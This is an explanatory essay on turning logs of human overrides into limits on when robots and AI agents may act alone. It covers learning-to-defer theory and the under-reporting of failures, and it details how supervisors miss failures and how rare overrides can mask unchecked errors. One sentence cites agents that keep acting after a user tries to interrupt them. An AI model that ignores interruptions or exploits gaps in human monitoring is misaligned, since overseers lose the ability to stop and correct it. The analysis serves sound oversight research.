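# Using logs of human overrides to decide where an AI agent may act autonomously

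## What an override log records and how it can set limits on autonomy

People who supervise AI systems sometimes stop them, correct them or refuse their requests. For example, a safety driver may take the wheel of a test car, or a programmer may click "reject" when a coding agent requests permission to delete a folder. Over time, a log of these overrides can suggest where the system still needs a person. An operator could use the log to identify situations in which the system should not act alone, if the log is reliable enough.

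Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries along the same few streets every day while a supervisor watches through its cameras. Over a few months, the supervisor takes over nine times at one crossing and almost never anywhere else. The operator could respond by making the robot stop at that crossing and wait for help. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a similar robot in Seoul, which remote staff steer through every crosswalk. However, the nine takeovers show only what the supervisor did, and the operator wants to know what the robot would have done without them.

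An *override* is a human act that stops, replaces or refuses what an AI system was doing or about to do. Roboticists mostly call this an "intervention". An *override log* is the stored record of overrides, with any context saved with them. *Deferral* is the system's own choice to pass a case to a human. A robot that halts at the kerb and calls a human is deferring, whereas a supervisor who brakes as the robot rolls towards traffic is overriding it. *Exposure* is how often the system acted autonomously in a given kind of situation, whether or not anyone overrode it.

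The *autonomy boundary* separates situations where the system may act alone from those where it must hand over or ask. It can include more than two levels of autonomy. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) represents the boundary as a function that takes a situation and an action and returns the levels of autonomy allowed. Its running example has four levels: a human does the job by hand, the machine asks for approval first, the machine acts while a person watches, or the machine acts unwatched. Because the function takes the action as well as the situation, the same robot at the same kerb might be allowed to wait without asking but need approval to cross.

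### Kinds of record

A supervisor taking over a moving robot acts under time pressure. They see the robot edging forward, guess what it will do next and take the controls, so nobody finds out what it would have done.

A refusal at a permission prompt (a software agent's request for human approval before one action) is much easier to interpret than a takeover. The agent has stated its proposed action but not yet taken it, and the person must either approve or refuse. A log of prompts can therefore include approvals as well as refusals, while a log of takeovers includes approvals only if someone arranges to record them.

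When a user interrupts a running agent, the step at which the log records the interruption may not be the step that went wrong. Users often hit stop several steps after the mistake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways in which people and agents fail each other, also lists agents that return control only once consequential actions have begun or finished, and agents that carry on after the user has tried to interrupt. The log should include failed attempts to interrupt, which software that records only successful stops will miss.

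People who correct finished work have the best information, since they can inspect the whole result. But their corrections come too late to prevent anything the agent did along the way, and some reflect taste rather than errors. An editor who rewrites an agent's opening paragraph may have found a false claim or may just dislike the tone.

Which of these a log contains depends heavily on when the designers involve a human. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language-model agents, describes three common arrangements: approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that halt the agent, for example when an operation is irreversible or confidence falls below a threshold. Halts caused by these triggers are deferrals. If an agent must ask before deleting files but may send e-mail freely, its log will contain many refusals about files and none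 about e-mail, so the log can't show which of the two it does badly.

Changing the limits on an agent's autonomy also changes what the log records. In the model of Basich and colleagues, a person can approve or disapprove an action only at the level where the robot asks first, and can override it only at the level where a person watches. At the top level, nobody watches and the robot receives no feedback. Once an operator lets the robot cross alone, the log gains no new overrides for that crossing, even if the robot crosses badly.

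### What a usable entry holds

A usable log entry must record the situation, the action the system proposed, the action actually taken, who took it and why, and the outcome, though most of these details are easily lost.

The situation is the hardest part of an override to record correctly, because the person may be reacting to something the system does not represent. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), the human's feedback depends on the visibility at a crosswalk and on the size and opening mechanism of a door. The robot has to discover that these features matter and add them to its model before it can predict the feedback with confidence. In the grocery robot's case, perhaps all nine takeovers happened on evenings when a low sun blinded the cameras. If the log stored only the location, limits based on it would bar the robot from the crossing at noon, when it manages well,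 but allow it to drive into the same glare two streets away.

The distinction between proposed and executed actions matters most when control passes between the agent and a human during a task. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of robots that learn, recommends storing three segments separately: the robot acting alone, the human in control, and the robot after it resumes. The log should also include what triggered the takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. In the survey's example, a robot arm reaches for a mug and misses, an operator takes over and corrects the motion, and the arm then resumes and completes the task. The survey counts this as an assisted episode even though the final segment was autonomous. A log of the outcome alone would record a success and omit the miss.

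The same confusion can corrupt training. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites TORL-VLA, a robot-learning method that gives the robot's earlier actions no credit for a success that came only after a human took over. The paper's general requirement is that each step in the record identify who acted, why control changed, and which later outcomes may count as evidence about the decision that preceded them.

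The most useful field in an override log for setting limits on autonomy is the reason the person stepped in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each carry out 20 web tasks alongside an agent, logged who took every step, and asked the participants afterwards why they had stepped in. Some had corrected a wrong click or broken the agent out of a loop. Others noticed only while watching that they had never mentioned which brand of toothpaste they wanted. People also stepped in to get past captchas and awkward menus, and some stopped the agent pre-emptively because it had gone wrong on a similar task before. Without the reasons, these interventions all look the same in a log. The limits on autonomy should probably change in response to wrong clicks, but hardly at all because a user forgot to mention a toothpaste brand.

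The supervisor's identity also matters. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four styles of supervision and left the "hands-off" group out when they trained their models, because that group's trajectories contained no interventions to learn from. Half of the tasks were identical for everyone, so the number of overrides in a log depended partly on who was supervising. An operator can notice this only if each entry names the supervisor.

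Logs in commercial use fall somewhat short of this. The AI company Anthropic documents the events that organisations can export from Cowork, an agent in its Claude desktop app. The event for each permission decision includes the time, the user, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and a source, which shows whether a person made the choice or a configuration setting or script made it automatically. The source matters because an automatic rejection is not a human override. The event does not include the person's reason or the tool's arguments, such as which file or address was involved. Cowork records the arguments in a separate event when a tool finishes running, so an analyst may struggle to reconstruct exactly what a user refused.

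The log also needs the runs in which nobody intervened, because the nine takeovers are almost impossible to interpret without them. Operators are tempted to discard these runs because they are numerous and dull. Nine takeovers in 12 trips over the crossing is a rate of 75%, while nine in 900 is 1%, and at that rate the crossing may be among the best-handled spots on the route. Gao and colleagues ask for a stated denominator with every intervention rate for this sort of reason.

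Runs without an override need recorded outcomes too, not just a count. In their survey, Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions do not necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase. If a robot clips a pedestrian's bag while the supervisor looks at another screen, the run will pass as a success unless a separate record shows what happened. That record also has to distinguish bad behaviour from bad data. The survey gives the examples of a dropped cup and a frozen camera. Both can end in an unsuccessful episode, but only the dropped cup is evidence of the robot's skill level.

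### Three ways to turn a log into a boundary

The simplest way is a count threshold. The operator picks a number, and the robot must wait for a person at any place, or on any type of task, with more overrides than that. If the limit is five takeovers a month and a crossing has nine, the robot stops there the next month and calls the office, whatever the weather or traffic.

Anyone can check a threshold on overrides, but a raw count mostly picks out busy places, and a rate is unstable where there have been few trips. Two takeovers in three trips is a far higher rate than nine in 900, but three trips are too few to justify redrawing a route. Before any counting starts, someone also has to decide which places to treat as the same kind.

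Some software already uses a similar method to loosen limits on autonomy. Anthropic's manual page *Commands* lists a command for its coding agent, Claude Code, that scans a user's past transcripts for common read-only tool calls and adds them to a list of calls that no longer need approval. The command selects calls by frequency, which reflects how annoying the approval prompts are more than how dangerous the calls are. The restriction to read-only calls presumably provides most of the safety.

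Developers can train a model on the whole log, including steps where nobody intervened, to estimate the probability that a person would step in, given the situation, the history so far and the action the system proposes. The system asks for help whenever that probability is high, so its limits don't depend on fixed places. If the grocery robot reached a crossing it had never used, at dusk and facing the sun, the model would give a high estimate because the conditions resemble those of the nine takeovers, and the robot would call the office.

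How well this works depends on how predictable people are, and the early results are modest. In the data of Guo and colleagues, there was about one step with an intervention for every seven without. Their best model, trained on 1,247 steps, classified 85.3 percent of the 251 test steps correctly. A rule of never asking for help scored the same, since most steps need no help. The published scores imply that the model caught 8 of 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. The team then built a trained predictor into a working web agent, which 16 participants rated 36.8 percent higher on average than its predecessor. Even a weak predictor may therefore make an agent more pleasant to use, but it would be a poor safeguard where mistakes are dangerous. The dataset was small, and a model trained on a larger log might do much better.

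The remaining way is staged promotion. The system starts with very little freedom and gains more as its correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct, falls. At first the supervisor approves every crossing the robot makes. Once the supervisor has had to correct fewer than two of the last hundred crossings, the operator lets the robot cross while the supervisor only watches.

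*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) already described machines becoming more independent as human interaction decreased. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. Published schemes for software agents add safeguards. For example, *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires human sign-off before every promotion.

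Staged promotion uses the log in a riskier way than a count threshold does. A threshold adds a restriction where overrides are frequent, so a needless override causes some delay and inconvenience. Promotion removes a restriction where overrides are rare, but they may be rare because the supervisor has stopped looking. The robot then gains freedom where nobody has been checking it. Weber and Taneja acknowledge the problem and recommend occasionally planting test cases to see whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

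All three methods assume that overrides track failures, so that people step in where the system would have gone wrong and leave it alone where it would have done fine. Basich and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the highest level of autonomy a system can handle without human overrides captures its "true competence". The assumption can be wrong both about takeovers and about their absence. The nine takeovers might have averted nine collisions, or they might all have come from one nervous supervisor who would have taken over however well the robot was doing. A crossing with no takeovers might be easy, or it might be where the supervisor usually checks on another robot. How closely overrides track failures surely varies between a test car, a web agent and a robot arm, so the case for using an override log to set limits on autonomy is only as strong as the evidence that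 overrides track failures in that setting.

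## Learning to defer: the theory of when a machine should hand over

Counting overrides is an indirect way to find the autonomy boundary. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine-learning theory, provides a direct one. It has an exact rule for whether the machine or the person should decide each case, and its theorems establish what data a machine needs to learn that rule. An override log contains only some of that data.

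### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the oldest version of the rule in papers of 1957 and 1970, the first of them on character recognition. It applies to a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of several labels, but which here may also decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule using a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and a fixed *c* between 0 and 0.5 for declining. If the classifier's best label has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for answering and *c* for declining, so the classifier should decline whenever *p* is at most 1 − *c*.

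If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the probability threshold for answering is 0.8. The machine should therefore answer whether its best label has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96.

Some of a software agent's mistakes are much worse than others, and the rule extends to that case. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, which is to decline when the expected loss reaches *c*. If wrongly deleting a folder is 50 times as bad as bothering the user, the agent should ask unless its chance of being wrong is below 2 percent.

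Someone has to choose *c*, and it's often unclear how many needless questions are worth one error. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) discusses two models that avoid this choice. One caps the error rate on answered cases at what the operator will tolerate and answers as many cases as possible within that cap. The other limits abstentions instead.

A more serious problem is that Chow's rule assumes the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when they are not, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recounts a related argument from 2016 that abstaining below a confidence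 threshold is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the best possible one.

### Adding the human's accuracy

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case the machine passes on, as if the person who receives it were equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In their example, a model that looks for skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it passes those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the human's expected loss is the same on every input.

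Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule for this setting. Let *m* be the probability that the model's best answer is right on this case, *h* the probability that the human would be right on it, and *c* the cost of asking, measured in errors. The machine should hand over when

*h* − *c* > *m*

and act when the inequality points the other way. At equality the two choices cost the same.

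Suppose the model has a 0.80 chance of being right and the human has a 0.90 chance. Count an error as a loss of 1 and an interruption as a loss of 0.05, so that 20 interruptions are as bad as one error. The expected loss is 0.20 if the machine acts and 0.15 if it defers (0.10 for the human's possible error plus 0.05 for the interruption), so it should defer. If an interruption counts as 0.15 instead, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.25 and the machine should act, even though the human is more likely to be right.

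The newer rule reduces to Chow's rule when the human is always right, because *h* is then 1. Otherwise, the two rules can differ a lot in practice. If the model and the human each have a 0.90 chance of being right and the penalty for asking is 0.05, the agent asks under Chow's rule, because 0.90 is below 0.95. Under the newer rule it acts, because asking would not improve accuracy and would still incur the penalty.

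This is already a problem for boundaries based on override counts, because the optimal rule depends on how often people would have been right, and the counts only show how often they stepped in. At a certain crossing, for example, a grocery robot might misjudge one trip in five, while remote supervisors watching through a laggy video feed misjudge one in four. If the log showed frequent takeovers there, a count threshold would make the robot stop and wait for help. The optimal rule would have it carry on alone, at least until the video feed was fixed.

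Both probabilities are conditional on what the machine can observe. The human may know more, as Mozannar and Sontag explicitly allow, but the machine has to decide whether to ask before it has that information. A robot that can't detect ice on the road can still learn that supervisors do much better than it does on cold mornings. If its records don't include temperature either, it can only learn how supervisors compare with it on average across icy and dry days.

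Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. Data on real decision-makers were hard to get, so they simulated the human with a second classifier that had one extra piece of information. The simulated human was wrong 24 percent of the time and the baseline model 29 percent. In one version, they made the simulated human less reliable on younger defendants by flipping each of its answers about them with 30 percent probability, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The system that had learned to defer passed more of the older defendants' cases to the human and fewer of the younger ones'. At its best, it was more accurate than either the model or the simulated human alone. A model trained only to reject could not make this adjustment because its training did not depend on who received the rejected cases.

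### Why training needs a surrogate loss

The rule depends on *h* and *m*, which nobody knows in advance, so the machine has to learn from examples when to defer. The obvious method is to adjust it to minimize the *deferral loss*, which is the number of errors the machine makes on the cases it keeps plus the number the human makes on the cases it hands over.

Modern training adjusts millions of numerical parameters in small steps, each in whichever direction lowers the loss. A small step usually changes no decision, so the deferral loss stays flat until a case flips from "act" to "ask", and then it jumps. Where the loss is flat, the training procedure has no direction to follow. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that, for this reason, minimising the deferral loss directly is computationally intractable for most families of models.

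Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss, but minimizing the surrogate may not minimize the deferral loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system chooses an expert and also decides whether to acquire extra information for that expert. Expert 1 has a deferral loss of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has a loss of 0.20 either way, so the right choice is expert 1 without the information. A natural-looking surrogate multiplies a loss for the first choice by a loss for the second. Its exponential version scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of that expert's two deferral losses, which gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. Expert 1's score is raised by the 0.90 loss, which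 comes from an option the system would never use, so training settles on expert 2 however much data there is.

A surrogate loss is *Bayes-consistent* if minimizing it over all possible functions also minimizes the deferral loss. This is a minimum requirement, but it doesn't guarantee the same result when a developer minimizes the surrogate over only one kind of model, such as neural networks of a certain size.

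*H-consistency bounds* give guarantees for H, the family of models that the developer can actually train, even when training is incomplete. Each bound is an inequality that holds for every model in H and every population of cases. It limits how far a model's deferral loss can exceed the best in H, as a function of how far its surrogate loss exceeds the best in H. Both sides of the inequality also include a correction term, the *minimizability gap*, which is the difference in loss between using the best single model in H for all cases and choosing the best model in H separately for each case.

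A further property, *realizable H-consistency*, applies when some model in H makes no errors when combined with the human. In that case, minimising the surrogate over H must find a model with zero deferral loss. Mao and colleagues point out that the other two properties don't imply this one, so researchers have to prove it separately.

### One surrogate, step by step

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is still the usual starting point. If a simplified grocery robot has two possible answers at a crossing, "go" and "wait", the method adds a third output, "ask". For each situation, the network scores each output, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

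Each training example consists of a situation, the true answer and the human's answer. The loss on it is

−log(share of the true answer) − log(share of "ask"), with the second term included only if the human was right.

Suppose the shares are 0.50 for "go", 0.20 for "wait" and 0.30 for "ask", and the true answer was "wait". If the human also said "wait", the loss is 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81, and training raises the shares of both "wait" and "ask". If the human said "go", the loss is only 1.61, and training raises the share of "wait" alone, which lowers the share of "ask" because the shares must add up to 1.

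Over many examples these pushes balance out. Suppose in situations like this one "go" is right 80 percent of the time, "wait" is right 20 percent of the time, and the human is right 90 percent of the time. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to 0.80, 0.20 and 0.90. Dividing by their sum, 1.90, gives about 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. "Ask" has the largest share, so the robot asks. If the human is right only 70 percent of the time, the shares are about 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, and the robot goes. In both cases the choice with the largest share is the one the optimal rule would make, and the consistency proof shows that this holds in general.

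A small change adds a penalty for asking. Each output is weighted by a fixed ceiling minus its expected loss, so outputs with lower expected loss get larger weights. In the earlier example, the human is right 90 percent of the time. With an asking penalty of 0.05 and a ceiling of 1.05, the weights are 0.85 for "go", 0.25 for "wait" and 0.90 for "ask", so the robot asks. With a penalty of 0.15 and a ceiling of 1.15, the weights are 0.95, 0.35 and 0.90, so the robot goes.

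One could instead train a model on the task, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare the two. This method is also consistent given unlimited data and flexible enough models, but Mozannar and Sontag found that it did worse when data or model capacity was limited. In one test, a simulated expert always classified five of ten kinds of image correctly and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, the two-model method reached 62.33 percent accuracy and the joint surrogate 70.12 percent. Joint training can help a small model by letting it use its limited capacity on the cases that the expert doesn't handle well.

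They also bounded how far a learned system can fall short of the best one in its family, for tasks with two possible answers. One term in that bound depends on the number of training cases multiplied by half the human's error rate. Good supervisors make few errors, so learning when they will be wrong takes a lot of data. If a supervisor errs 4 percent of the time, 10,000 cases count as only 200 for that term.

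### Several experts, and experts who change

A company may have several supervisors on shift, a specialist on call and a larger, slower model. Mao and colleagues treat each of these as an expert with its own cost on each case. They distinguish training the predictor and the deferral function together from a two-stage approach, which takes a fixed predictor and learns only the choice among experts. The two-stage approach suits an operator who has bought a robot or an agent and can't retrain it. Earlier surrogate losses for several experts lacked realizable H-consistency. Mao and colleagues constructed new ones that have it, and proved that one of their joint-training surrogates also has an H-consistency bound and is Bayes-consistent.

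These guarantees are a poor guide to how well training works in practice. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) tested the same surrogate in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, using a standard set of images in ten classes and simulated experts. The resulting classifier was right about 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and the whole system reached 70.3 percent accuracy. The surrogate's training signal becomes very weak when the model starts far from any acceptable answer.

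Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss works poorly with many experts. It rewards every expert who was right, and all the outputs compete for shares of the same total, so adding near-copies of one expert can overwhelm the classifier's own training signal. Montreuil and colleagues propose a *decoupled* surrogate, in which one part of the network estimates the probability of each label and a separate output for each expert estimates the chance that this expert is right, without any competition between them. With 32 largely redundant simulated experts, the decoupled system was 91.9 percent accurate, compared with 71.2 percent for the older surrogate and 90.8 percent for a classifier with no experts. The gap between the two surrogates was much smaller with answers from real people on a related image set, where the decoupled system scored 96.2 percent and the older surrogate about 95.6 percent.

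I expect the separate estimates to matter more than the accuracy for setting limits on autonomy, because an operator can use them to see where each supervisor is reliable.

With one expert and equal weight on the two parts of the surrogate, the excess deferral loss is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. To guarantee a system within one percentage point of the optimum, training would have to bring the surrogate loss to within 0.00005 of its minimum. The bound is therefore reassuring mainly because it shows that driving the surrogate loss toward its minimum also drives the deferral loss toward its own.

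Supervisors also get tired, change shifts and improve with practice. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns as cases arrive, while experts come and go and their accuracy drifts. After each case, the system receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. This is much closer to a deployed robot's situation than learning from a complete training set is.

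In a small share of cases, the algorithm has to pick at random among all the available options, because otherwise it would never learn about the ones it has stopped choosing. On the paper's main schedule, this share is 10 percent at the thousandth case and 1 percent at the millionth. The average shortfall against the best fixed strategy then shrinks towards zero if the models are linear and some further technical conditions hold. Random choices are harmless when sorting news articles, one of the tasks Dang and colleagues tested, but at a busy crossing a random choice sometimes means driving into traffic.

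### The data behind the theorems, and the data in a log

Mozannar and Sontag's theorems assume training cases drawn independently from the population that the system will serve, each with the true answer and the human's answer. The table compares these requirements, and two more from the decision rule, with a typical override log.

| What the theory needs | What an override log usually holds |
|---|---|
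| The situation as the machine observes it | Time, place and some sensor data, often without the feature that prompted the override |
| The true answer in every case | Rarely known after an override; otherwise known only if someone recorded the outcome |
| The human's answer in every case | Present where someone stepped in or answered a prompt, missing elsewhere |
| The human's accuracy after a handover | Reactions to what the machine was already doing or proposing |
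| Independent cases from the population to be served | Clusters of similar cases, collected under the old limits on autonomy |
| The costs of errors and of asking | Usually nothing |

The most serious problem is the lack of true answers. A researcher who knows that a picture shows a cat can mark both the model's answer and the human's. But a crossing has no such label, and because either the robot or the supervisor drives, the log records at most how one of them performed.

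Human answers in an override log are concentrated where a supervisor was watching and saw something worrying, which makes the missing answers harder to fill in. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method with human answers for only some of the cases. They had 50,000 images without human answers and 5,000 with them, trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the human would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The resulting system was 96.29 percent accurate, compared with 95.22 percent for the simulated human annotator alone. But they had chosen the 5,000 at random, and they knew the true label of every image. Statistical corrections for selective records exist, but the one that Montreuil and colleagues use in their work on advice requires each item to have a known, non-zero chance of being recorded, and that chance must be unrelated to the outcome once the situation is taken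 into account.

Permission prompts come closer to what the theory needs, because the person answers every time. But the person is judging the agent's proposal, so an approval doesn't show what they would have done if the agent had handed over the task. People may also judge a case differently once they have seen a machine's suggestion.

Madras and colleagues note that the human answers needn't come from the person who will receive the cases, since decision-makers tend to share habits. An operator could therefore pool answers from many supervisors, though this would lose some precision if one of them is unusual.

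Gaps in the log can change whether the robot should act alone. Suppose the log shows nine takeovers in 900 trips over a crossing. Supervisors who are handed the crossing get it right 97 percent of the time, and asking carries a penalty equivalent to 2 percentage points of accuracy, so the robot should act alone only if its own chance of being right is above 95 percent. If the nine takeovers caught every mistake, the robot is right 99 percent of the time and should cross alone. But the log would look the same if the robot made 90 mistakes and the supervisor, busy with other robots, caught only nine. In that case the robot is right 90 percent of the time and should ask.

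### Which guarantees carry over

The decision rule carries over completely because it only compares expected losses. An operator with decent estimates of *h*, *m* and *c* from crash reports, simulation or audits can apply it without any theorem about learning. As with Chow's rule, poor estimates put the boundary between acting and deferring in the wrong place.

The consistency theorems carry over to override logs only in a technical sense. If a developer trains on a log with a consistent surrogate loss, using "somebody stepped in" as the label, then with enough data and a flexible enough model the system will converge on the best possible prediction of whether somebody would step in. That prediction is useful, but the optimal rule depends on whether the human or the machine would be right. A bigger log makes the system better at imitating the supervisors, including their habit of ignoring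 a crossing where the robot often goes wrong.

The bounds for limited amounts of data apply less well. They assume that cases are drawn independently from the population to be served, but nine takeovers by one supervisor in one foggy week are far from independent. Moving the boundary also changes the population. A robot allowed to cross alone at night will meet situations that hardly appear in a log of daytime trips. The online results tolerate changing conditions better, but they require feedback on whether each chosen action was right and opportunities to try the alternatives, neither of which an ordinary override log provides.

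An operator can restore many of the missing conditions for a modest sample of cases. They could pick 500 crossings at random, whether or not anyone intervened, show supervisors the video up to the moment of decision with the robot's choice hidden, and ask whether it should go or wait. Reviewers would then judge from the rest of the recording which was right. Each crossing would have a supervisor's answer and something close to the correct answer, and the random selection would make the sample representative of current trips. The override log could still help to decide where to sample more heavily, as long as the operator records the sampling rates. However, the supervisors' measured accuracy would probably be too high, because they are under less pressure at a desk than when taking over a moving robot.

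## What the absence of an override does and does not show

Most supervised trips leave no override in the log, and developers often count this in the robot's favour. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes robot-learning methods that treat the lack of an intervention as approval of what the robot did. Such methods need supervisors who judge the robot's behaviour almost perfectly. *MILE* (2025), which models how people decide when to step in, mentions a method that assumes less. It penalises the robot in states where a person intervened and gives every other state a reward of zero. To choose between these methods, a developer has to know how many failures pass without an override.

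### From failure to log entry

Five things have to happen before a failure of the grocery robot appears in its override log. The robot has to encounter the situation, act autonomously there, and fail or be about to fail. A supervisor then has to notice in time and take over, and the software has to store the takeover in usable form. If any step is missing, the log has no entry, and an analyst can't tell which step was missing.

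For one kind of situation, the expected number of entries is

*N* × *f* × *d* × *r* + *P*

where *N* is the exposure, *f* the failure rate, *d* the *detection rate* (the share of failures that the supervisor notices and acts on) and *r* the *logging rate* (the share of overrides that the software stores in usable form). Each rate is a share of the cases that got through the step before, so the multiplication is exact even if the steps influence one another. *P* is the number of logged *precautionary overrides*, which people make although the system would not have failed.

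Suppose the robot makes 1,000 autonomous visits to each of two crossings, and supervisors make no precautionary overrides. Crossing A is open and well lit. The robot fails there on 2 percent of visits, supervisors catch 90 percent of the failures, and the software stores 90 percent of their takeovers. Crossing B is behind parked vans, where the video and data connection are poor. The robot fails there on 5 percent of visits, supervisors catch 30 percent of the failures, and the software stores 50 percent of their takeovers.

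| | Crossing A | Crossing B |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous visits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 20 | 50 |
| Failures caught by a supervisor | 18 | 15 |
| Expected log entries | 16.2 | 7.5 |
| Failures nobody caught | 2 | 35 |

With a threshold of ten entries, the operator would make the robot wait for help at A and let it continue alone at B, the more dangerous crossing. More data would only make the operator more confident in this mistake. After 10,000 visits to each crossing, the log would contain about 162 entries for A and 75 for B, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

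An analyst who has only the log and the visit counts can't discover the error, because the entries for B fit three explanations equally well. The robot could have a failure rate of 5 percent with 15 percent of failures reaching the log, or a failure rate of 0.75 percent with every failure reaching the log. It could also never fail, with a supervisor who sometimes overrides it unnecessarily.

Statisticians who work with under-reported counts have the same problem. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) notes that, without further assumptions, perfect reporting is always a valid explanation of the data. Longer records don't generally help. In disease surveillance, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) found that models with different reporting probabilities can fit the same series of case counts almost equally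 well.

Outside knowledge can separate the factors, but the answer then depends on that knowledge. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) corrected tuberculosis counts in Brazil using a prior estimate of the reporting rate, and acknowledged that a different prior might have changed the corrected counts. It also warned against assigning a variable to the wrong part of the model. Darkness at a crossing, for example, could increase overrides by making the robot fail more often, or reduce them by making supervisors notice fewer failures.

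The detection rate also varies with the type of failure. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to intervene when its progress stalled. A stalled robot gives a supervisor time to react, while one that rolls smoothly into the road may not, so the log will probably overrepresent slow, visible failures relative to fast ones. Even a recorded override is fairly weak evidence that the robot was doing the wrong thing, because the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of the corrections in *Q-OIL*.

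Supervisors may also miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on visual search, in which people made more errors when targets were at most 10 percent of what they looked at. The effect appeared in simulated airport screening and in real breast-cancer screening. If a software update halves the robot's failure rate and supervisors also become half as likely to notice each failure, overrides fall by three quarters even though failures fell by only half.

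### A thousand visits without an override

If somebody was watching, a log with no overrides still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Statisticians calculate it with the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. To derive this, suppose the event has probability *p* on each trial, so the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

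*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting on new keyhole operations. None of the published series included a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

For 1,000 visits without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. But 1,000 visits without a recorded override are weaker evidence, because the chance that a visit leads to one is *p* × *d*, where *p* is the failure rate and *d* is the share of failures that lead to a recorded override. The rule limits that product, so the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* visits is 3/(*n* × *d*). If supervisors catch 13.6 percent of failures, as people reviewing dangerous commands did in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in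 Claude Code* (2026), the limit rises to about 2.2 percent. If the software also loses half of the overrides, it rises to 4.4 percent. At that catch rate, even with perfect logging, the operator would need about 7,400 visits without an override to bring the limit back to 0.3 percent.

If the detection rate is unknown, a log without overrides puts no upper limit on the agent's failure rate, because a supervisor who never looked at the screen would have left the same record. A detection rate measured on one type of failure may be wrong for another. Supervisors might catch nearly every stall but never notice that the robot passes too close to dogs.

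The rule also assumes that trials are independent and carry equal risk. A thousand visits in one dry fortnight provide little evidence about rain. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022) advise in *Missing data as data* that anyone applying the rule to large, unplanned datasets should use the *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. In their example, insurance records can show zero burglaries among households that had no insurance.

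Drug regulators treat missing reports with similar caution. When a side effect is discovered after a drug's launch, companies have to state how common it is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the official guidance is to use the rule of three and not the rate of spontaneous reports. The rule of three can make a side effect look more common than it is. An override log resembles a collection of spontaneous reports because each entry depends on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it. For any count of zero, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A robot's operator can usually look up the number of visits but often doesn't know how thorough the detection was.

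### Outcomes that an override hides

An override also hides what the robot would have done next. If a supervisor stops the robot at the kerb, the robot may have been about to stop anyway. *ValueFormer* (2026), a method for detecting robot failures, doesn't use the takeover flag directly as a failure label, partly because the frames recorded during a takeover show the human's actions.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines this kind of gap in bail decisions. A judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether they will fail to appear. The known outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample. If a model recommends releasing someone whom the judge detained, the records can't show which of them was right.

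Courts record whether released defendants appear for their hearings, but many operators never check how runs without an override ended, so their logs also lack those outcomes.

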